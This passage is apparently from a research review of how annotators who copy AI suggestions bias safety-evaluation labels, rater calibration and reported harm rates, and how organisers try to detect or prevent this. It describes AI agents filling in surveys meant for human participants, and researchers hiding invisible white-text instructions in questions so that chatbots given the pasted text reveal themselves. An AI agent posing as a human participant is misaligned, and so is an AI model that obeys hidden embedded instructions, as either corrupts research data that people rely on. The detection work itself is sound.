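Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because suggestions also change the minds of people who have already answered. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 people classified news articles as left, centre or right, then reconsidered after seeing GPT-4's label and explanation. They became more confident whether or not GPT-4's label matched the publisher's usual leaning. That leaning is a rough standard for a single article, so some of the labels that didn't match it may have been right. The odds of switching were about three times as high with a detailed explanation as with a brief one.

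The evidence that explanations help people spot bad suggestions is poor. A preregistered experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who saw an LLM's explanations agreed more with its labels and with one another.

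Effort also matters, because accepting a suggestion takes one click, while rejecting it may mean rereading the text and defending a different answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 annotators on a task that has correct answers. Each annotator saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors. Half of the annotators had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure.

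Those annotators rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). The extra work therefore pushed the labels towards the AI's answers without increasing the number of mistakes. An organiser can avoid this by making it equally hard to agree and disagree with the AI. A form that asks for a written reason only when the annotator disagrees will probably get too little disagreement.

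A bonus for the most accurate 10% of annotators didn't improve accuracy, and people who saw three wrong figures at the start were no more alert afterwards. But annotators who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't show whether the suggestions helped or hurt on balance. They also set no strict time limit, but they cite earlier research in which anchoring grew stronger when people had less time to decide, which is a concern when contractors have a quota of passages per shift.

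### More agreement, less variety

Agreement between annotators, which organisers often take as a sign of good labels, is no longer one when all the annotators have seen the same AI suggestion.

Suppose three annotators each label 80% of outputs correctly, with independent errors. An AI is also right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs. Now let the annotators see its answer, and suppose that the copied share is one half. (The copied share is the fraction of labels that repeat an AI's answer instead of the annotator's own judgement.)

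| | No suggestions | Half of labels copied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of one annotator | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 68% | 76% |
| Accuracy of the majority label | 90% | 85% |
| AI's agreement with the majority label | 74% | 91% |

Each annotator is as accurate as before, and they agree more, but the majority label is less accurate because copying the AI leads them to make some of the same mistakes. In the last row, as with GPT-4's F1 score, the unchanged AI appears to have improved a lot.

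If the AI in this example were right 95% of the time, copying would make the majority label better. Agreement would rise in that case too, so an organiser can't use it to judge whether copying has improved the labels. Beck and colleagues also cite an older study which found that errors were more systematic in labels based on machine suggestions than in purely human labels, where they were more random.

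Copying labels from an AI can also hide disagreement among annotators. In the DICES conversations, 51 of 112 annotators rated the reply about the Holocaust unsafe, so a panel of three would have an "unsafe" majority about 43% of the time. If the annotators copied half of their labels from an AI that called the reply safe, only 23% of them would rate it unsafe, and a panel would have an "unsafe" majority 13% of the time. If the AI called the reply unsafe, a panel would have that majority 82% of the time. In both cases, the labels would show fairly strong agreement with the AI about a reply that divides people almost evenly.

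*Crowdsourcing or AI-Sourcing?*, an opinion article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, warns of this loss of variety but recommends building AI into annotation work. It predicts that people will gradually move from labelling items to auditing AI-produced labels, and recommends that platforms train workers for this and be open about the use of AI. Openness would at least let later users of the data know which labels had AI input. How well people audit labels varies with the task.

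### When people catch the AI's mistakes

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, annotators caught 82% of planted errors in which a digit was wrong and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, they caught 31%.

This makes a large difference to whether human review is worth having. After review, the share of correct labels is

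(AI's accuracy × share of right answers that reviewers keep) + (AI's error rate × share of wrong answers that they fix)

Suppose an AI is right on 95% of outputs and reviewers keep 98% of its right answers. If they fix 82% of its errors, accuracy rises to 97.2%. If they fix only 31%, accuracy falls slightly, to 94.6%, because they introduce more errors than they fix. Labelling harm usually means applying a written policy, so many of the AI's errors will probably be the kind that people in this experiment mostly missed.

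Reviewers have less to add as AI improves. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) suggests that AI now often labels better than the people who would review it. In its tests, LLMs agreed with trained human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, while crowdworkers agreed with the coders less. Agreement with coders doesn't guarantee that a label is right, but an untrained annotator who defers to such a model may well produce better labels than one who doesn't. The organiser could then get the same benefit more cheaply by using the model directly.

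The 2024 round of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems organised by the US standards institute NIST, tested whether human review adds anything. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared four ways of judging how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3:

- NIST's professional assessors judged every passage.
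- GPT-4o removed the passages it considered irrelevant, and assessors judged the rest without seeing its grades.
- GPT-4o removed the same kind of passages, and assessors saw its grades for the rest and could change them.
- GPT-4o judged everything.

Upadhyay and colleagues used the grades to score 77 entries from 19 teams. GPT-4o's grades ranked the entries in nearly the same order as the fully manual grades did (Kendall's tau of 0.89 on the usual measure of the quality of the top 20 results). Having people check or complete GPT-4o's work did not bring the order any closer to the fully manual one. They conclude that the mixed methods had no obvious benefit to justify their cost.

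The comparison could easily have missed a small benefit, because each of the three groups of assessors judged different queries, about 30 per group. No two assessors judged the same query independently, so it's unknown how closely two fully manual rankings would have matched. A ranking can also be good even when many of the grades behind it are wrong.

The per-query results show signs that assessors anchored on GPT-4o's grades. When assessors couldn't see those grades, the average per-query tau between the ranking based on their own grades and the ranking based on GPT-4o's was 0.55 for full sets of passages and 0.62 for filtered sets. When they could see them, it was 0.72. Some of this increase may be due to the queries being different.

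Filtering reduced the assessors' reading by about 40%. A similar filter in a safety evaluation would help annotators less than it seems to, because it would remove mostly harmless outputs and leave them to read nearly all the harmful ones. It would also hide from them any harmful outputs the AI missed.

### Help that improves judgements

Other experiments did find a benefit, and in the clearest cases the AI gave people something they could check.

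OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) gave its critiques to contractors from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code, look things up, and delete or rewrite any of the AI's comments.

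Contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique wrote substantially more thorough reviews than contractors who worked alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they included fewer trivial complaints and invented bugs. Code suits this kind of collaboration because a reviewer can often test whether a reported bug is real.

The critiques seemed to help outside code too. CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. People reviewed each answer it flagged along with its critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. When a second annotator rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The real benefit is probably smaller than this gap, since CriticGPT had already selected the suspicious answers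 and its critiques may have persuaded some reviewers to find fault. McAleese and colleagues warn that critic models may remove some human biases but introduce new and consistent ones.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, separated good influence from bad more carefully. People recruited on Prolific judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with high-quality reference labels. A fact-checking AI with web search was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for their majority verdicts.

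The AI checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and the raters' when it was low brought overall accuracy to 89.3%, better than either alone.

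Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of help on the hard sentences, each with a different group of raters. These results are for individual raters:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and the AI's verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

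Showing annotators the AI's verdict and reasoning raised accuracy most when the AI was right and lowered it most when the AI was wrong, so overall it gave no significant improvement. Showing them the evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, and it was the only kind of assistance that raised accuracy overall.

The combined system reached 91.3% when the raters were given evidence. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the raters in that round could have taken part in earlier ones. In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer improved raters' judgements of the hard sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made those judgements worse. An organiser who finds that assistance helps new annotators should therefore test it again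 after a few weeks.

Assistance may also make the work less tiring. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), annotators who labelled the moral arguments in posts about vaccination reported more than 60% less exhaustion when they had an LLM's labels and explanations. These are self-reports, and suggestions can make the work less tiring by sparing people from thinking. But tired annotators also make mistakes, so the benefit still matters.

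### Arranging the work so that people judge first

An AI's verdict is therefore most likely to improve a label when the AI is better than the annotator at that kind of item, or when the annotator can check the verdict. For contested questions about harm, neither may be true. In those cases, it is safest for annotators to record their own judgement before they see any suggestion. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced people's over-reliance on AI. The news experiment showed that the AI can still influence annotators who do this, but the organiser then has two labels. The first can serve as a human reference label, and the difference between the two shows how much influence the AI had.

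The language-learning company Duolingo used a version of this to relabel short sentences by what they reveal about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026, *WhoSaidIt*). Experts first used an LLM to find recurring patterns in the old labels, and turned these into more precise guidelines. An LLM then labelled a sample, and the team selected mainly sentences on which it disagreed with the old labels. A trained annotator labelled these afresh without seeing the LLM's answers. A senior expert then reviewed some of the remaining disagreements, and the annotator's label stood unless there was clear evidence against it. This procedure uses the LLM to find doubtful labels while limiting its influence on the new ones. It is still likely to miss mistakes that the LLM shares with the old labels.

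When annotators need help before they answer, an AI can set out several options instead of recommending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) asked 450 people to find illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and say which German law each one broke. One group saw a single law highlighted with a short justification, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help. When the researchers planted errors in the AI's advice, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right law more often than those who saw one recommendation, and their mistakes were less serious. The single recommendation allowed faster decisions when it was correct. The task resembles labelling harmful outputs, where annotators also have to match a text to a rule.

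*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) has people write the criteria and an LLM apply them. Dietz argues that reviewing an AI's verdicts leads people to rubber-stamp them, and that experts asked for one overall score without support get tired, overlook details and change their standards as they go.

In her prototype, an expert reads anonymised answers from several AI systems, highlights important passages and writes notes about what a good answer should contain. In one example, about the avocado trade in Mexico, the expert notes that rising demand has attracted criminal groups. The LLM rewords the note as a question that it can check against any answer, and the expert can edit the wording. The expert also marks each point as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. Before accepting a point, the expert can see which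 answers the LLM has matched to it, which helps show whether the wording is too broad or too narrow. The LLM then checks every answer against every point, and the results add up to a score.

For a safety evaluation, the points to avoid might include "gives a dose without asking about other medicines" or "tells the reader not to see a doctor". People would decide what makes medical advice harmful, and the LLM would only have to find it. If someone disputed a score, the evaluator could trace it to a particular point and passage.

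Dietz lets the expert adjust the weights after seeing how the systems rank. This is meant as a quality check, but it could also let an expert tune the evaluation until it confirms what they already believed. A fixed list can miss kinds of harm that nobody thought of. Dietz describes a prototype and gives no data on whether its scores are more accurate than those from ordinary labelling. The LLM can also misread an answer when it looks for a point, so people would still need to check a sample of its matches, and they should make their own judgments before seeing what it found.

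## Do the rater's errors and the annotators' use of AI compound?

The two effects multiply. Careful human labels let an evaluator remove an automated rater's average error from the score. If a fraction of those labels repeat the rater's own verdicts, that fraction of the error remains. The combined effect is tiny when annotators rarely use AI, as seems to be the case on Prolific, and large when most of them do. Copied labels can enter both when a developer trains the rater and when someone checks it.

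### Copied labels in the training data

A rater trained on labels that annotators copied from an AI learns that AI's tendencies. In the DICES conversations, 63% of annotators rated a reply that recommended tea for a cough unsafe. GPT-4 tended to be more lenient than people about advice. Suppose annotators copy 30% of their labels from an AI that always passes replies like this one. The share of "unsafe" labels then falls to 0.7 × 63%, or 44%. A classifier that learns these shares accurately and flags anything above 50% would now pass such replies, which it would have flagged without the copying.

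When this AI always passes a certain kind of reply, the classifier now flags such a reply only if more than 71% of careful annotators object (0.5 / 0.7). It still flags replies that nearly everyone finds unsafe, so the added errors are mostly on contested replies.

The developer may not notice the change. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on human comparisons of chatbot answers after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of them. With 10% of the comparisons swapped, accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. For the smaller of two models, it halved when about 16% of the comparisons were wrong, and for the larger, when about 33% were.

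If annotators copied 30% of their labels from an AI that is wrong on 5.5% of outputs, like the rater in the worked example, only 1.65% of the labels would be corrupted. But unlike random swaps, those errors would fall on the same kinds of output each time, so a model could learn them as a rule. Wu also found that swapping the closest 30% of comparisons reversed 40% of the smaller model's preferences, while swapping the clearest 30% reversed only 23%. Annotators may also be most tempted to ask a chatbot about close calls.

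### Copied labels in the calibration sample

When the annotations are used for checking, an evaluator can calculate the effect exactly by assuming that annotators who do their own work are always right and that the others are equally likely to copy on any output. The calculation here uses the rater from the worked example, which flags 13.5% of outputs when 10% are harmful.

In a sample of 1,000 outputs, this rater raises 45 false alarms and misses 10 harmful outputs. Suppose annotators copy 30% of their labels from the rater, for example because the developer's LLM judge and the annotators' chatbot are the same model. On average, they mark 13.5 of the false alarms as harmful and 3 of the missed outputs as harmless. The sample appears to contain 100 + 13.5 − 3 = 110.5 harmful outputs, or 11.05%.

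In prediction-powered inference, the rater's own average cancels out, so the corrected rate is, on average, just the harmful share among the human labels. With a copied share c:

corrected rate = (1 − c) × true rate + c × uncorrected score

The Rogan-Gladen correction also gives 11.05%, because the copied labels make the rater's sensitivity look like 93.7% and its specificity like 96.5%.

| Copied share | "Corrected" rate | Rater's agreement with the labels |
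| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 10.04% | 94.6% |
| 30% | 11.05% | 96.2% |
| 80% | 12.8% | 98.9% |

The 1% row roughly matches the rate of ChatGPT use on Prolific, and the bias there is far smaller than the sampling error of any realistic calibration sample. In the 80% row, which roughly matches the highest estimate for Mechanical Turk, the correction removes only a fifth of the rater's error.

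Copying also makes the estimate look more precise. With 1,000 labels, a copied share of 30% lowers the standard error of the simple prediction-powered estimate from 0.73 to 0.62 points, because the labels differ less from the rater's verdicts. With 5,000 labels and the same copied share, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10.5% to 11.6% and exclude the true rate.

The bias can go in either direction. If a lenient rater caught half of the harm and raised no false alarms, its uncorrected score would be 5%. If annotators copied 30% of their labels from the rater, the corrected rate would be 8.5%, still below the true rate of 10%. An underestimate is more dangerous in a safety evaluation because it makes the model look safer than it is.

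The assumption that annotators copy at random is probably the weakest. Copying makes no difference on outputs that the rater labels correctly, because a careful annotator would have given the same label, so the corrected rate depends only on how many of the rater's mistakes are copied. If annotators copy 60% of those mistakes, perhaps because the outputs are hard, the corrected rate is 12.1%, even if they still copy 30% of labels across the whole sample.

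### Copying from a different AI

Annotators may well use a different AI from the one behind the rater. Suppose their AI has the same sensitivity and specificity as the rater, but its errors are independent of the rater's. It would also flag 13.5% of outputs, so the corrected rate at a copied share of 30% would again be 11.05%.

Agreement, however, now falls. The two AIs give the same verdict on 82% of harmful outputs and 90.5% of harmless ones, or 89.65% overall. The rater's agreement with the labels is therefore

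0.7 × 94.5% + 0.3 × 89.65% = 93.0%

In an intermediate case, the annotators' AI repeats half of the rater's mistakes and makes as many new ones. Agreement then stays at exactly 94.5%, the same as with clean labels, and the corrected rate is still 11.05%. So an evaluator can't use agreement to tell whether copying has biased the result. Copying raises agreement if the annotators' AI agrees with the rater more often than careful annotators do, and lowers it if the AI agrees less often.

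Choosing a rater by its agreement with the annotators' labels can also lead a developer to pick the less accurate one. Suppose a second rater is more accurate than the first: it is right on 97% of both harmful and harmless outputs, and its errors are independent of the first rater's. If annotators copy 30% of their labels from the first rater, the first agrees with 96.2% of the labels and the second with 95.4%. The first rater agrees with more of the labels whenever the copied share is above about 23%.

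### Does a majority vote help?

Suppose three annotators label each output, each copies 30% of the time from the same AI, and each decides independently when to copy. The majority label repeats the AI's verdict when at least two of the three copy, which happens with probability

3c² − 2c³ = 0.27 − 0.054 = 0.216

Voting therefore cuts the copied share from 30% to 21.6% and the corrected rate from 11.05% to 10.76%. It changes neither figure when the copied share is 50%, and raises both when the share is higher. If annotators copy 80% of their labels, 89.6% of the majority labels repeat the AI's verdict, and the corrected rate rises from 12.8% to 13.1%.

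Voting works much better if the three annotators use three different AIs whose errors are independent. At a copied share of 30%, the corrected rate would then be 10.03%, because two AIs would rarely make the same mistake on the same output. The more often different AIs make the same mistakes, the less protection a panel gives.

### Conditional independence

Many of these calculations assume that labellers are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know whether an output is harmful, knowing one labeller's answer doesn't help you predict the other's. Suppose two labellers each miss 10 of 100 harmful outputs. They will both miss about one of the 100 if they are conditionally independent, but the same ten if one copies the other.

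Choi and colleagues need this assumption to estimate a judge's error rates from imperfect annotators' labels, but not to estimate the harmful-output rate alone. When 30% of labels are copied, annotators catch 97% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 1.5% of harmless ones. An evaluator who knows these two rates can recover the true harmful-output rate of 10% with the earlier correction for annotators' errors.

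Estimating the rater's own sensitivity from the same labels goes wrong. Let x be the share of outputs that are harmful and that the rater flags. The annotators and the rater both flag 10.35% of outputs, and under conditional independence this should satisfy

0.1035 = 0.97 × x + 0.015 × (0.135 − x)

which gives x = 0.106. But only 10% of outputs are harmful, so the rater's sensitivity comes out at 106%, which is impossible. The method assumes that annotators' mistakes have made the rater look worse than it is and adjusts its sensitivity upwards, when copying has already made it look better. An evaluator would at least notice a figure of 106%. At a copied share of 10%, the same calculation gives 95%, which looks plausible and is still 5 points too high.

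This also requires knowing how reliable the annotators are. Choi and colleagues point out that when this is unknown, a single label per output generally can't determine the true rate, however many outputs people label. For example, if an evaluator finds a corrected rate of 11.05% and knows only that the copied share is between 0 and 30%, the true rate could be anything from 10% to 11.05%, before accounting for sampling error.

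### Why different AIs make the same mistakes

Different AIs learn from much the same text, so they can pick up the same mistakes. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, warned that this might make their judgements highly correlated. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, allowed for this in a formal model of annotators who label some items themselves and copy an LLM on the rest. The model assumes that an annotator's own judgement and an LLM's answer are correlated only because both depend on the truth, but that two LLMs' answers can be correlated for other reasons too. They also tested five commonly used LLMs on two subjective labelling tasks and found that the LLMs' answers usually remained correlated even after accounting for another LLM's answer.

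*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger comparison, of more than 350 LLMs. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

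This measure doesn't carry over directly to harmful-or-harmless labels, because with only two options, two raters that are both wrong about an output always give the same label. What matters instead is how often they are wrong about the same outputs. Another of Kim and colleagues' results is more relevant here. They scored other models against leading models' answers instead of the answer key. Each of these judges overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own mistakes.

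More recent judges share errors too. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three LLM judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. The judges assessed about 5,000 pairs of an output and a criterion that people had also rated. When one decision model, Jev, made its most confident errors, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

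Rao and Callison-Burch note that when several judges confidently contradict a human label, the label may be wrong, or the annotators may have followed an unwritten convention. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. So if annotators had copied from one of these judges, the others would probably have appeared to agree better with people.

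Training can also create shared errors. A rater that starts out independent of the annotators' chatbot will learn some of the chatbot's mistakes if it is trained on labels copied from the chatbot. If the labels used to check the rater are copied from the same chatbot, they will hide those mistakes. Clean labels at the checking stage would prevent this, because the corrected rate depends on the labels in the calibration sample and not on how the rater was built. A developer who can closely supervise only some of the labelling should probably supervise the calibration sample.

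### Circular evaluation

An evaluated system can also come to share the rater's errors because it has used the rater. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) calls this circularity and demonstrates it with 60 search systems from the 2024 round of TREC. An LLM judge named Umbrela and human assessors had both graded the systems' results, and they disagreed about which system was better in about 8% of pairs.

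Dietz and colleagues then re-sorted every system's results by Umbrela's grades. The human assessors' scores improved, so using a judge inside a system can help. But when Umbrela also did the scoring, its scores disagreed with the assessors' on 18% of pairs. Umbrela gave twelve systems scores above 0.95 out of 1, but the assessors' scores for them were only 0.68 to 0.72.

A safety evaluation could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer runs the rater from the worked example on the model's 1,000 outputs and blocks the 135 that it flags. The remaining 865 include 10 harmful outputs (1.2%), all missed by the rater. Scoring the filtered model with the same rater therefore gives a harmful-output rate of 0%. Careful annotators would find a rate of 1.2%, but they would find about 0.8% if they copied 30% of their labels from the rater, and about 0.2% if they copied 80%.

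A developer may create such a circle unintentionally. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that LLM judges favour models trained on text written by the judge itself, by a model it is descended from, or by another model in the same family. Annotators who consult the LLM that wrote the text might share this preference, and the human labels would then seem to confirm it.

### Has anyone observed the whole chain?

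The copied-share figures above are derivations. No published study appears to have tested the whole chain, from annotators who copy an AI, to a rater trained or checked on their labels, to the reported score. Dietz argues that errors compound when people follow an AI's suggestions and their judgements are then used to train or calibrate a judge, but gives no measurements.

Researchers have observed how annotators' use of AI affects checks of a rater when that use is allowed. As described earlier, GPT-4 scored much better against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues also compared the two LLMs with each other, and Llama's average F1 score was 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against labels from people working without help. So annotators who copied GPT-4 would probably have made Llama look better too.

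Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested that prediction directly in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, using parsers, which are programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. Trained students produced three sets of reference labels for the same 360 sentences, one from scratch, one by correcting the output of the Turbo parser and one by correcting the output of the RBG parser. The table shows the share of words for which each parser found the right grammatical link and labelled it correctly.

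| How people made the reference labels | Turbo | RBG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From scratch | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| By correcting Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| By correcting RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

Each parser gained 6 to 7 points when people had started from its own output, and 2 to 3 points when they had started from the other parser's. The two parsers agreed with each other on 87.3% of words, more than either agreed with the labels made from scratch, so this is a case where copying from a different program raises agreement. The higher scores didn't reflect better labels, since students who compared the sets without knowing their source preferred the labels made from scratch in roughly 60% of disagreements. Berzak and colleagues' annotators had months of practice, so the effect is less likely to be limited to careless or inexperienced people.

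The evidence for the training half is weaker, because Wu's wrong labels were random swaps, not copies of an AI's answers. To test both halves together, researchers could randomly assign annotators to work with or without a chatbot, build and calibrate a rater from each group's labels, and compare both corrected scores with labels from supervised experts. Even if 30% of the labels were copied, the expected bias would be only about one percentage point, and detecting it would take thousands of labels. If 1% were copied, the bias would be too small to detect in practice.

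## Can annotators' use of AI be detected or prevented?

Organisers can reduce hidden AI use, but no measure tested so far has reliably stopped it. Detection is harder, because most tools look for chatbot-written text, and a label is usually a single click. One method can find copied labels by comparing annotators, but it mainly catches people who copy nearly everything, and it also flags some careful annotators.

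### Requests and obstacles

In the largest prevention experiment, from July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues had 720 Prolific workers summarise medical abstracts. Some workers were asked indirectly to use their own words, some were asked directly not to use LLMs, and the rest got no request. Within each of these groups, some saw the abstract as ordinary text, some saw it as an image, and some couldn't copy or paste. The table shows a text classifier's estimate of AI use in each of the nine resulting groups of about 80 workers.

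| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy-paste disabled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut AI use by a little over 40%. Each measure had a smaller effect on its own, and the indirect request had no significant effect. The margins of error are about 4 to 7 points, so small differences between groups could be due to chance.

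The direct request alone may have reduced workers' admissions of AI use more than their actual use. The share who admitted using ChatGPT fell from 16% to 3%, while the classifier's estimate fell only from 28% to 24%. Veselovsky and colleagues warn that strict measures can make people less willing to admit AI use and can remove evidence of it. If workers can't paste, for example, the organiser can't look for pasted text.

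Directly asking workers not to use AI also lowered the share of essential keywords in the summaries by 6.2%, even among summaries classified as human-written. This may be because the classifier had missed some good AI-written summaries, and these became rarer after the request.

Xu and Malkin tested similar measures in their 2025 survey about drones. On Prolific, they added a page saying they needed real people's opinions and asking participants to agree to work without AI. Their checks then flagged none of 50 people, compared with 4 of 50 without the page. The difference could easily be chance, since zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

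But a request is easy to add, and it also stops some AI agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told each of three commercial agents to fill in each version of the survey 30 times. Claude's agent completed the ordinary version 17 times and never completed the version with the request. Perplexity's agent completed 21 of the ordinary version and 7 of the version with the request, and Gemini's refused both versions every time.

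Blocking copy and paste worked badly on Mechanical Turk. Of 51 participants, 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question, and 14% had no keystroke records, which suggests that they had tampered with the page's code. Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% still used AI. They found 84% without the block, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because they had to look for different signs of AI use when copy and paste was blocked.

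Annotators who can't use AI may still not do the work. Preventing AI use could therefore make labels worse, because an AI that is right on 94.5% of outputs produces much better labels than someone who clicks at random.

Blocking pasting does little to prevent the use of AI in labelling, because an annotator who clicks "harmful" has nothing to paste. Showing the text as an image no longer helps much either, because current chatbots can read a screenshot or a photo taken with a phone.

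### Pay, contracts and dismissal

Workers on research platforms have risked little by breaking a ban on AI use. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers paid for all 60 submissions in which a worker had used ChatGPT despite visible instructions not to, counting only submissions where the researchers had decided whether to pay.

Better pay might reduce annotators' use of AI, but the evidence is limited. A few of the researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues thought that workers use AI less when the pay is fair, the task is meaningful and there is enough time to do it. On Prolific, however, AI use was more common in better-paid studies. Those studies may have been harder, so this doesn't show that higher pay encourages AI use.

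Labelling companies seem to be much stricter. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which have more than 10,000 contractors. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which is too vague to give a rate. Another had used AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which hires contractors for such projects, told Cox that its contracts ban LLMs and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

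The threat of dismissal works only if annotators expect to be caught. An internal document tells reviewers of contractors' work not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because they "are not reliable." It tells them instead to judge the overall pattern, including repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work.

Most of these signs appear only in written comments. If a contractor only picks the better of two answers, the only sign left is speed, which may be misleading. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took longer than everyone else (a median of 607 seconds versus 372), although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

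A ban on AI also doesn't prevent other bad work. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

### Tools for detecting AI use

Prolific offers researchers two automatic checks. One uses more than 15 kinds of behaviour, such as pasting and switching tabs, to look for people who use AI to answer open-ended questions. The other looks for AI agents. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) gives Prolific's own test results for both, and compares the agent check with other methods on 125 people and 125 surveys completed by agents. The table also includes results from university researchers.

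| Method | What it looks for | Reported performance | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking an LLM whether a text is AI-written | AI-written text | Wrongly flags 6–42% of answers from before ChatGPT | Zhang and colleagues |
| Similarity to sample AI answers | AI-written text | Wrongly flags 0.2–18%, depending on settings | Zhang and colleagues |
| Frequent tab switching | Chatbot use | Matches paste-based flags for 80% of people | Xu and Malkin |
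| Prolific's text check | Chatbot use | 98.7% precision, 0.6% false positives | Prolific (vendor) |
| Prolific's agent check | AI agents | No errors | Prolific (vendor) |
| Mouse tracking | AI agents | Catches 94%, wrongly flags 4% of people | Prolific (vendor) |
| Visual illusions | AI agents | Catches all, wrongly flags 29% of people | Prolific (vendor) |
| Ordinary attention checks | AI agents | Catches 32%, wrongly flags 14% of people | Prolific (vendor) |

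The high precision that Prolific reports for its text check depends on how common AI use was in its test. If the false positive rate is the share of genuine answers that the check flags, the reported precision and false positive rate can both be true only if at least 31% of the test answers came from AI. If only 1% of answers came from AI, a check with the same false positive rate would flag at most 10 AI answers and about 6 genuine ones out of 1,000, so more than a third of the people it flagged would not have used AI.

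Copy and paste records are probably the most useful evidence of AI use in written answers. Xu and Malkin went through their data by hand and found that these records, together with participants' own admissions, flagged every response that looked AI-written. They had no independent record of who had used a chatbot, though, and people can avoid this check by retyping the text.

Some organisers hide instructions in their questions to catch people who use AI to answer. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people on Prolific and ended each open-ended question with an instruction in small white text to mention "Nexis", an AI tool that doesn't exist. People can't see the instruction, but they copy it if they copy the whole question into a chatbot. Li and colleagues also disabled copy-paste for these questions, which may have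 made the hidden instruction useless by preventing people from copying it. They acknowledge that their measures weren't foolproof.

An unusual question can also help detect AI use. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 named a scientist (six chose Alan Turing), while only one of the other 153 participants named a scientist. Treating such an answer as a sign of AI use would therefore flag few people who weren't otherwise suspected, but it would miss about two-thirds of suspected AI users.

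### Why these tools mostly fail on labels

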